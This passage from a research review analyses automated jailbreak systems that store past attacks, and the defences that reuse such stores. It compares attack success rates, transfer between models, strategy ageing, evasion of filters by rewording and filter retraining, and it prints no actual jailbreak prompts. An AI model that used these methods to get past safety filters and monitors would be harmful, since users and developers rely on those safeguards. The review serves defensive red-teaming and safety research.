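TRAP never succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B, whether it used a fixed store, a growing store or no retrieval. With ten attempts per goal, the tests that Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh ran on this model add up to 9,220 failed attempts. For the 520-goal run alone, treating the goals as independent, the 95% upper limit on the true ASR is

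$$1-0.05^{1/520}\approx0.6\%.$$

TRAP's evaluator missed 42% of jailbreaks in the comparison with human raters, so it may have missed a success here. It is unlikely to have missed many, since the chance of missing five in a row at that rate is about 1%. The four rival attacks also failed on every goal, so the problem was not specific to TRAP's store.

A growing store is hard to start on such a target. TRAP saves only prompts that succeed or nearly succeed, and *JailbreakSkill*'s system keeps a new procedure only if it solves at least one goal. MemoAttack could begin learning sooner because it also records failed attempts that raise the judge's score.

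A model that resists one set of stored attacks may still be vulnerable to others. On GPT-5.4, the initial library in *JailbreakSkill* solved 13.9% of AdvBench goals, compared with 62.5% after the system wrote new procedures, although it also had more calls by then. The procedure with the highest average single-attempt ASR (42.1%) solved no AdvBench goals on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the full library solved 41.9%.

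TRAP without retrieval failed on only one of 52 goals on DeepSeek-V3.2, so retrieval could have added at most two percentage points. Retrieval cut failures by 50% on GPT-4o-mini (from 40 to 20), 39% on Llama 4 Scout (from 18 to 11) and 40% on Mistral-7B (from 5 to 3). The small percentage-point gain on Mistral-7B may therefore reflect a lack of remaining goals more than a weaker effect, though five failures are too few to be sure. Retrieval had room to help on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but failures there rose from eight to ten.

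A store can also reduce the number of attempts needed when it can't raise the ASR much. In *JailbreakSkill*'s AdvBench test, trying procedures in random order solved over 93% of goals on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1. Ranking the procedures by their records added only one to four percentage points, but it cut the average number of calls by about half on all three models (from 3.51 to 1.71 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro). On GPT-5.4, where attacks on most goals used up the whole budget, the average fell only from 9.53 to 9.12.

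### When the store grows

TRAP's results don't show that a store becomes more useful as it gains new successes. Its growing store solved 243 of 312 goals across the six models on which any attack succeeded, compared with 261 for the fixed store. The table also includes a longer run of 520 goals, which gave the growing store ten times as many goals to learn from.

| Target model | Fixed store, 52 goals | Growing store, 52 goals | Growing store, 520 goals |
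|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 94.2% | 92.3% | 94.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 78.8% | 75.0% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 90.4% | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.2% | 96.2% | 97.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.5% | 44.2% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.8% | 76.9% | 78.1% |
| Average | 83.7% | 77.9% | 79.4% |

In the 52-goal runs, the growing store did worse on five targets and tied on the sixth. GPT-4o-mini accounts for nine of the 18 lost goals. Average ASR was only 1.5 points higher in the 520-goal run than in the 52-goal run, a smaller gap than we would expect if new entries steadily improved the attack. This comparison is rough because the 52 goals may be easier or harder than the full benchmark.

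Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh do not include a comparison of fixed and growing stores among their controlled comparisons. They caution that the two growing-store runs are independent evaluations, and that randomness in TRAP and in the target's responses can change the ASR. The same caution applies to comparing either run with the fixed store. The results give no sign that growing the store helped TRAP, but they are not firm evidence that it did harm.

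Growth of the store could plausibly make retrieval less useful. TRAP's own successes come from its existing strategies and templates, so they may resemble one another more than the varied prompts in the initial store do. If they fill the list of closest matches, TRAP will retrieve the older prompts less often. TRAP filters new entries for near-duplicates, but that would not remove prompts that use the same approach in different words.

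MemoAttack's results give more support to the idea that a growing memory helps. As its memory accumulated over 400 goals, the average number of attempts per goal fell from about 20 to 11, though not steadily. The ablations by Zhang and colleagues are better evidence because they compare versions on the same 150 goals. The full system and a version unable to create or adapt strategies had different outcomes on 13 goals, and the full system solved 12 of those. If the two versions were equally good, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time.

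MemoAttack also discards most of the strategies it creates. In a portion of its logs covering 232 goals, it promoted 80 new strategies to its main pool and rejected 354. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the rules for promoting and retiring strategies, the system failed on 20 goals it had previously solved and solved three it had previously failed. TRAP's growing store has no comparable trial period for new entries, which may be one reason for the different results. The two studies also measure different things, since a system could come to use fewer resources, as MemoAttack did, without any change in its ASR.

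### Transfer to another model

A red team may want to reuse a store built against one model on another. *JailbreakSkill* tested this with seven procedures that its system had written while attacking GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6. These were the procedures that had solved the largest number of previously unsolved goals on those models. For each procedure and goal, the team generated one prompt and sent it to the original target and to two models that had not been used to create the procedures, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM 5.2.

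The test used held-out goals from the benchmark on which each procedure was developed. The table gives the attack success rate after one attempt.

| Entry | Original target | ASR on original target | ASR on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | ASR on GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | GPT-5.4 | 46.5% | 77.2% | 58.4% |
| B | GPT-5.4 | 23.6% | 33.6% | 6.4% |
| C | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 55.6% | 32.3% |
| D | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.4% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
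| E | GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| F | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.3% | 30.4% | 23.9% |
| G | GPT-5.4 | 33.9% | 60.7% | 55.4% |
| Average | | 36.2% | 40.6% | 25.6% |

On average, the entries appeared to transfer well to DeepSeek-V4-Pro and moderately well to GLM 5.2, but entries A and G account for much of that. Excluding those two, the entries solved an average of 34.6% of goals on their original targets, 29.3% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 13.1% on GLM 5.2. Entry E solved 44.4% of goals on its original target and none on GLM 5.2.

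DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an easier target. The initial library had already solved 97.9% of AdvBench goals on it within ten calls, compared with 13.9% on GPT-5.4. Its higher average therefore does not mean that the entries suited it better than the models they came from. Running the original 16 procedures on the same held-out goals would show whether entries learned from another model's failures add anything to a general library.

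Only responses that the judge scored 5 out of 5 counted as successes, so the attack success rate (ASR) does not capture some partial transfer. On GLM 5.2, entry D had an ASR of 3.0%, but 57 of its 67 responses scored 3 or 4. In these, the target often provided some relevant information without fully achieving the goal.

The team repeated the test on 55 JailbreakBench goals that had not been used to develop the entries. Average ASR was lower on every target, at 29.1% on the original targets, 35.3% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 20.3% on GLM 5.2. But entry G alone solved 70.9% of the goals on GLM 5.2, so the seven entries together must have solved at least that many. A varied store can therefore transfer well even if most of its entries don't, as long as the system has enough attempts to find the ones that work.

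That may be why JailExpert's earlier tests look so much better. Wang and colleagues tested one model with a whole store of attacks built against another.

| Target model | Store from Llama 2-7B | Store from GPT-4-Turbo | Store from the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-13B | 94% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 89% | 89% | 96% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The only loss of more than one point was on GPT-3.5-Turbo, where both borrowed stores scored seven points below the store built from attacks on that model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models shared weaknesses because their architectures or safety training were similar. JailExpert succeeded so often against these models, which date from 2023 and 2024, that the test could detect little difference between stores. JailExpert also updates its records during an attack, so a borrowed store gradually adapts to the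 new target.

TRAP's records also suggest that transfer is uneven. Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh ranked its eight most frequently used families of strategies by performance on each target. The family that ranked first on DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked last on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rankings are not a controlled comparison, because TRAP chose how often to try each family. Still, a rule that selected strategies for one of these models by their performance on the other would probably start with poor choices. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether MemoAttack's memory transfers between targets, and they leave the question of whether it could make an attack worse to future work.

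### Ageing after a model update

An entry's record shows how it performed against a particular version of a model. When the developer retrains the model to refuse that kind of attack, the entry stops working, but the selection rule will keep favouring it until its record includes enough new failures.

Suppose an entry succeeded in 45 of 50 trials, and an update then cuts its real success rate to 10%. Using the smoothed rate from earlier, with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, its expected estimate after $m$ more trials is

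$$\frac{46+0.1m}{52+m}.$$

The entry's recorded success rate takes 50 trials to fall to 0.5, where it ties with an entry that has succeeded in half its trials. An entry with nine successes in ten trials would take only ten more trials to fall that far. A long record is an advantage while the model stays the same, but it makes a store slower to adapt when the model changes. Keeping separate records for each model version would avoid this, but each record would start with little evidence. MemoAttack instead tracks recent results and retires strategies whose performance declines.

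The clearest evidence that jailbreaks become less effective as models are updated is still the study of public prompts by Shen and colleagues, who found that most had low success rates on a later version of ChatGPT. Tests of attack systems are harder to interpret. In *RedAgent*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that GPTFuzzer, which uses human-written templates, had no success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It still did well on some other models, which they attribute to developers not having defended those models against popular templates. They argue that a system that depends on such templates fails once the templates stop working. This is plausible, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have resisted the templates from the start. To show that stored attacks lose effectiveness over time, researchers would need to test the same attacks on successive versions of one model.

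Wang and colleagues make a similar argument about fixed seed templates. They found that GPTFuzzer improved with fresher templates, but this doesn't show that templates age, because they ran the experiment on Llama 2-7B, an open-weight model that does not change after release.

Xu and colleagues' RedAgent stores general strategies and successful attempts, with each attempt labelled by its kind of goal and the strategy it used. They expect strategies to be harder to defend against than templates, since an attacker model can express one strategy in many ways. But RedAgent's strategies came from public jailbreak prompts and earlier research, so it still depends on what others had already discovered.

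An attack that keeps no store avoids outdated entries. In *JailbreakSkill*'s ten-call test, attacks without a store had the highest attack success rate on AdvBench against three recent proprietary models.

| Target model | *JailbreakSkill*'s library | Best attack without a store |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | PAIR, 29.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.4% | TAP, 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.9% | TAP, 66.5% |

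The library did best on the other five targets. Its procedures came from published attacks, and developers of newer models may have trained against some of them. The HarmBench results fit this explanation less well, because the library led there on the same three models, by 0.7 to 5.8 points. The kind of goal seems to matter as well as the age of the attack.

### Many entries with the same idea

In the part of MemoAttack's logs covering 232 goals, the most used strategy accounted for only 5.1% of uses, and the top 20 for 23.6%. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the system does not keep repeating the same few strategies, which can happen even with a large store.

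The stored strategies look less varied when grouped by origin. One initial strategy and its adapted descendants made up 167 of the 730 strategies in the logs, but accounted for 35% of uses and 57% of credited successes (169 of 294). The system can credit more than one strategy for the same success. If an update blocked the weakness that this family exploits, many entries could become less effective at the same time, although some descendants might have changed enough to survive. Zhang and colleagues rightly see the family as a sign that adapting a good strategy works, but this adaptation can also make the store less diverse.

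Xu and colleagues also found that the five most successful strategies accounted for over half of the successes on each model they analysed. On GPT-4, a single strategy accounted for 58.7%. A system that learns from its successes will tend to reuse strategies that have worked, so these shares reflect both how well a strategy works and how often the system tries it.

*JailbreakSkill* provides a better measure of variety because it tried each of its 16 initial procedures once on every goal. On average, 7.1 procedures per target model solved at least one AdvBench goal that the other 15 missed, and 10.8 did so on HarmBench. A store that keeps only the procedures with the highest overall success rates could therefore fail on goals that the full set would solve.

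### Small and contaminated stores

Wang and colleagues also tested JailExpert with a poor initial store of cases. In one condition, the store contained cases from only 30% of the 110 test requests, and in the other it contained cases from failed attempts. They evaluated both on the remaining 70% of requests. They label the results Scenario 1 and Scenario 2 without saying which is which, but the order in which they describe the conditions suggests that Scenario 1 is the small store.

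| Target model | Usual store | Scenario 1, probably the small store | Scenario 2, probably the contaminated store | ReNeLLM, no store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-13B | 91% | 78% | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 98% | 90% | 96% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 79% | 90% | 96% |

The average loss was 14 points in the first scenario and five in the second. Judging by the published efficiency figures (ASR divided by number of queries), each scenario added less than one query per goal. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, however, JailExpert did worse in both scenarios than ReNeLLM, which keeps no store. A poor store can therefore make a system less effective than a simpler attack it would normally beat.

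Contamination by failed attempts may also be milder than contamination by failures mislabeled as successes, which is the kind an unreliable judge would produce in ordinary use. A pattern that fails on one request can work on another, so a collection of failures can still contain useful material. When JailExpert picks an individual entry, it multiplies similarity by past success rate, so an entry with only failures gets a score of zero. If a lenient judge had recorded the same failures as successes, the entry would get full weight.

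### Which models the tests cover

The limits described here come from tests on several generations of models.

| Study | Target models |
|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 2-7B and 13B, Llama 3-8B, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh | Mistral-7B, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B |
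| Zhang and colleagues | Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.1, Qwen3.5 |
| *JailbreakSkill* | GLM 5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Llama-3.3-70B, MAGIC-14B, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

Zhang and colleagues say they did not test frontier proprietary systems such as Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 because automated search needs so many calls. None of the other four studies tested those two models either. *JailbreakSkill* has the most recent proprietary targets, but it compared ways of ordering a library and never removed it. The ablations that removed retrieval or memory from TRAP and MemoAttack used other models. It is therefore uncertain how much a store adds against the newest proprietary models in the table, although attacks with a store clearly succeed on some goals.

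Deployed systems may also have safeguards outside the model, such as a classifier that checks inputs or responses. Wang and colleagues added four safeguards, one at a time, to four of JailExpert's target models. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, had the largest effect. It lowered ASR from 95.5% to 62.4% on GPT-4-Turbo and from 76.4% to 55.8% on GPT-4, but by only about ten points on Llama 2 and nine on Llama 3. Each of the other three safeguards lowered ASR by less than seven points on every model.

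Wang and colleagues conclude that existing defences offer limited protection, and suggest that classifiers miss new attacks because their training data is out of date. That conclusion fits the three weaker safeguards, but a drop of 33 points on GPT-4-Turbo is substantial. These runs tested only the complete system behind a safeguard, so they do not show whether its store helps there. That would require a matching run without the store.

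Xu and colleagues also tested RedAgent on 60 popular custom GPTs, applications that people had built on ChatGPT and published in OpenAI's marketplace. They reported finding 60 severe vulnerabilities, with an average of two queries each, and disclosed them to the companies concerned. RedAgent wrote its own goals to suit each application, for example asking a coding assistant for harmful code. The result shows that RedAgent could find serious failures in deployed applications in 2024, but it can't be compared with an ASR on a benchmark, where the attacker doesn't choose the goals.

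## What defenders can do with the same store

Defenders can compare incoming prompts with stored jailbreaks, train a filter on the stored jailbreaks, or test each new version of a model against them. Stored jailbreaks are valuable to attackers because they may work again, but reusing them also makes them easier to stop. These defenses help more when new attacks closely resemble earlier ones.

### Recognising attacks by retrieval

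*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that works much like the attack systems in reverse. It runs outside the target model and keeps three collections: known jailbreak prompts, summaries of attack strategies from research papers, and harmful responses that earlier jailbreaks produced. Operators can add to these collections without retraining any model.

When a prompt arrives, GuardrailAgent retrieves the three most similar jailbreaks and refuses the prompt if the match is close. Otherwise, it checks the prompt against the strategy summaries. A prompt that passes both checks goes to the target model, and the system compares the response with its stored harmful responses. If this comparison catches an attack, the prompt becomes a candidate for the store.

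Other defences use retrieval to change what the target model reads. *RePD* (2024) finds the known jailbreak template most similar to the incoming prompt. It then shows the model how to separate such a template from the question inside it, so the model can judge the question itself. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) instead retrieves examples of safe behaviour.

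Chang and colleagues tested GuardrailAgent on three older models with weak safety training, so that the models' own refusals would not obscure the defence's effect. The table shows the share of attack prompts that GuardrailAgent detected, with the range across target models, beside the results for Llama Guard 4.

| Attack | GuardrailAgent | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 93–94% | 69–73% |
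| GPTFuzzer | 100% | 75–86% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 72–73% |
| WildJailbreak, a public collection | 88% | 54% |
| TAP | 78–91% | 49–56% |
| PAIR | 70–77% | 49–67% |

Prompts from GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN, which start from existing templates, have similar meanings even when the wording differs. TAP and PAIR produce more varied prompts, which are harder to match.

These rates include attacks that would have failed anyway. On jailbreaks that produced harmful responses from one target, the overall detection rate was 88.5%. The prompt checks missed 13.7% of them, and the response check caught only 15.9% of those, so about 115 of every 1,000 successful jailbreaks would escape both. The system can't learn from these because only attacks that the response check catches can enter the store.

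To test the defence on attacks missing from its database, Chang and colleagues started it with no stored knowledge and let it learn only from its own response check. Detection began at 3.3% and averaged 80% after about 90 attack prompts. The defence learned to detect fixed-template attacks from only a few examples, but its detection of TAP and PAIR remained much weaker. It therefore depends on seeing some examples of an attack first.

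An attacker could also reword a prompt to avoid a match. When the researchers replaced words with synonyms to make prompts less similar to stored ones, more prompts got past the retrieval check, but overall input-side detection improved. They suggest that the rewording may have weakened patterns that the strategy check relies on, but weaker patterns would make attacks harder to detect, so this does not explain the improvement. The rewording targeted only the retrieval check, so an attacker who optimised against both checks might do better.

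GuardrailAgent wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. This difference matters because most users are not attackers. If 100 of 100,000 requests were jailbreaks, then at these rates GuardrailAgent would catch about 94 of them and block about 1,600 harmless requests, while Llama Guard 4 would catch about 72 and block about 100. A language model wrote the harmless test prompts, so the rates for real users could differ.

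The checks are also slow. Screening a prompt took 6.8 seconds on average, and screening a response took another 3.6. Performance depends on the language model that runs the checks. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered overall detection on one target from 93.9% to 87.8%.

### Adapting a filter from a few attacks

Defenders can also use stored attacks as training data. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a filter could adapt after seeing very few examples. They used six jailbreak strategies, with separate sets of goals for the examples, for new attempts with the same strategies, and for modified versions of those strategies. The targets were GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each with an input filter.

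All five methods started with a language model writing variants of the observed jailbreaks, with 1,000 attempts for each strategy. One method then trained the filter on these variants. Another retrieved the five examples most similar to each incoming prompt and gave them to the filter. The other three used text-matching rules, a simpler classifier, and protective text added to the user's prompt.

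Training the filter worked best. With one observed example per strategy, it reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attempts and 93.6% on modified versions. Text-matching rules were also effective on new attempts but lost much more of their effect on modified ones. Retrieval held up better than the rules on modified attempts, but not as well as training. A defender who can retrain a filter may therefore have a better use for the store than retrieval.

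Much of the benefit came from the generated variants. Across new and modified attacks, the ASR was about 12% when the filter was trained without variants and 1.3% when it was trained on the full set. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before, though Peng and colleagues note that this may be partly because it was trained on the same kind of user queries that they used to measure refusals.

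The modified attacks were still versions of the six strategies that the defence had seen, so the experiment provides little evidence of how it would handle an entirely new strategy. The approach also depends on developers being able to identify successful jailbreaks afterwards. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate where a single harmful answer could cause serious damage, because developers respond only after an attack has succeeded.

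Later systems automate more of this process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) looks for inputs unlike its training data and updates itself on them. It reached its best detection rate after a median of two update steps, although some attacks took up to 38. It lost little of its earlier ability. But *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that AdaptiveGuard never adapted to two new categories of harmful content, because the requests looked ordinary and did not trigger its detector.

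Ming and colleagues developed a system at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, to update a filter in commercial use. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples, and the system keeps mainly those that the current filter gets wrong. It trains the next version on these and all the examples kept from earlier threats.

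An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Between April and June 2026, the system completed updates for 14 of 15 new threats. The remaining threat involved a language that the models writing the training data handled poorly. These results come from real use, but the company's own team reported them.

Ming and colleagues argue that defences that store and retrieve past attacks must encounter an attack before they can store it, and that they handle variants poorly. GuardrailAgent's results support the first criticism. Its strategy summaries partly address the second, but it still detects varied attacks less reliably. The first criticism also applies in part to Ming and colleagues' own system, which needs examples of a new threat before it can respond.

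### Replaying past failures

A developer of language models can replay stored jailbreaks after each update to check that old faults have not returned, which is a form of regression testing. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the MemoAttack entries with the strongest records for this, or to update filters and monitor for recurring attacks.

A model that blocks stored jailbreaks may still be vulnerable to new ones. Suppose a developer has 200 stored jailbreaks that each succeeded once against the old version of a model. The developer replays each one against the old and new versions, then has a red-teaming system search for new attacks on 200 other goals, separately for each version.

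| Test | Successes on the old version | Successes on the updated version |
|---|---|---|
| 200 stored attacks, replayed once | 120 (60%) | 6 (3%) |
| 200 goals, newly searched attacks | 80 (40%) | 72 (36%) |

The updated model blocks 97% of the stored attacks, but the success rate of new attacks falls by only four percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The developer has fixed most of the known failures without making the model much harder to attack in new ways.

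The developer also needs to replay the attacks against the old version, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Only 120 of the 200 attacks succeed again on the old version. Without that run, the developer might credit the update with stopping 194 attacks, when 80 of the 200 would have failed anyway. A single replay can also miss an attack that works only some of the time. An attack that works 20% of the time has an 80% chance of failing on one replay, but only a 33% chance of failing on all five of a set of independent replays.

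If a developer trains a model on the stored prompts and then tests it on them, a pass may show only that the model has learned to refuse those exact prompts. To test whether the fix extends further, the developer could keep some attacks that use the same strategies out of training and run them on the trained model.

Ming and colleagues' release rule includes a regression test. A new version of the filter can go into use only if its F1 score is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and drops by no more than five points on any earlier one. The F1 score combines the share of harmful inputs that the filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Small losses could still accumulate over many updates, because the rule compares each version only with the one before it. This did not happen with the first threat, where the score was 96.7 after the first update and 96.2 after the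 sixth.

The same updates show that success on old threats can be a poor predictor of success on the next one. The table covers the five threats that came after the first.

| New threat | Original filter | Last version before training on it | First version trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial misinformation | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Physical-harm misinformation | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Gambling facilitation | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
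| Second jailbreak technique | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Third jailbreak technique | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Training on earlier threats raised the score on the next one by about seven points on average, and training on the new threat itself added another 36 points. Three of the five threats were new subjects rather than new jailbreak techniques, but the two techniques followed the same pattern.

A regression test also needs harmless requests. The original filter had a fairly good score of 84.1 on the second technique while blocking 67% of harmless requests written in the same style. Training reduced that rate to 1.7%, and a test that replayed only the attacks would have missed most of the improvement.

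### Filtering attacks built from seeds

In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence that defenders can filter recurring attacks. They tested 17 attacks on up to nine models, first without added defences and then with eight defences, applied separately and together. The table shows average ASR for nine of the attacks, including results with PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta.

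| Attack | Starts from existing jailbreaks | No added defence | PromptGuard | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | Yes | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | Yes | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| GPTFuzzer | Yes | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| MasterKey | Yes | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | No | 57% | 12% | 2% |
| COLD | No | 45% | 39% | 17% |
| PAIR | No | 64% | 56% | 16% |
| TAP | No | 65% | 59% | 19% |
| DrAttack | No | 63% | 57% | 36% |

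LAA, the strongest attack when no defence was used, never succeeded once PromptGuard was in place. Chu and colleagues explain that attacks built from the same seeds are easy to filter because they lack diversity and look different from ordinary requests. GCG needs no seeds, but the text it produces is so unusual that a filter for improbable text reduced its ASR from 57% to 9%.

GuardrailAgent's results follow a similar pattern, but they do not independently confirm it. Chang and colleagues took many of their attacks from JailbreakRadar, and the two papers share several authors.

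The near-zero rates also don't reflect the effect on ordinary users, because Chu and colleagues didn't measure how often the defences blocked harmless requests. This could become a serious problem when eight defences are used together. If each wrongly blocked 2% of harmless requests, and their errors were independent, together they would block about 15%. The target models are also old now, and Chu and colleagues tested only 17 of the more than 200 attacks they say exist.

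It is uncertain how far the finding applies to attacks that retrieve from a growing store. A system that closely copies stored prompts may be easy to filter, while one that stores general strategies and rewrites each prompt may produce text more like PAIR's or TAP's. Zhang and colleagues did not test defences against MemoAttack, and they say future work should test safeguards against attackers with persistent memory.

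Such an attacker could adapt to the filter as well as to the target model. If a filter blocked most of MemoAttack's strategies, their success records would worsen and the system would switch to others, including any the filter missed. JailExpert still succeeded on many goals behind Llama Guard, but testing for this adaptation would require measuring whether the filter became less effective over time, with and without the attacker's memory.

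### Holding and sharing a store

A store that is useful for testing a model is also useful for attacking it. Zhang and colleagues say that red teams should treat prompts, logs and memory records as sensitive. They recommend that any public release remove dangerous details, restrict access and serve a clear defensive purpose. Their paper reports overall results and a redacted description of the memory, but omits harmful goals, successful prompts and the target's harmful answers.

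They also say that researchers who find weaknesses in deployed systems should tell the model's developer and other affected parties before publishing widely. Chu and colleagues similarly commit to informing organisations including OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek.

Redaction makes the store less useful to defenders, because a developer can't replay an attack from its name and success rate. A useful regression test needs the full prompt, the goal, the model version and the judge's verdict. One reasonable arrangement is to give affected developers the complete entries and publish only counts and general descriptions.

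Researchers differ in what they release. Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh have published TRAP's core implementation, and Peng and colleagues released their benchmark with its attacks and defences. Ming and colleagues released nine test sets, arguing that papers on new attacks rarely provide data that others can use to test their filters. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that publishing a defence can also inform attackers. Their own system fills its store from public datasets and research papers, so it depends on others publishing their work.

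A defender's store can also raise privacy problems, because it may contain prompts from real users. Chang and colleagues offer a mode that keeps no prompts or responses. They say the system retains only anonymised summaries or embeddings when it learns from missed attacks. But in their description of the method, the system stores the missed prompt itself as a candidate entry, so operators would need to check what their installation keeps.

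Defenders also need to control what enters the store, because someone could send misleading examples to try to corrupt a filter that learns from live traffic. Ming and colleagues keep a human check at the start of each update for this reason, even though it slows the process.
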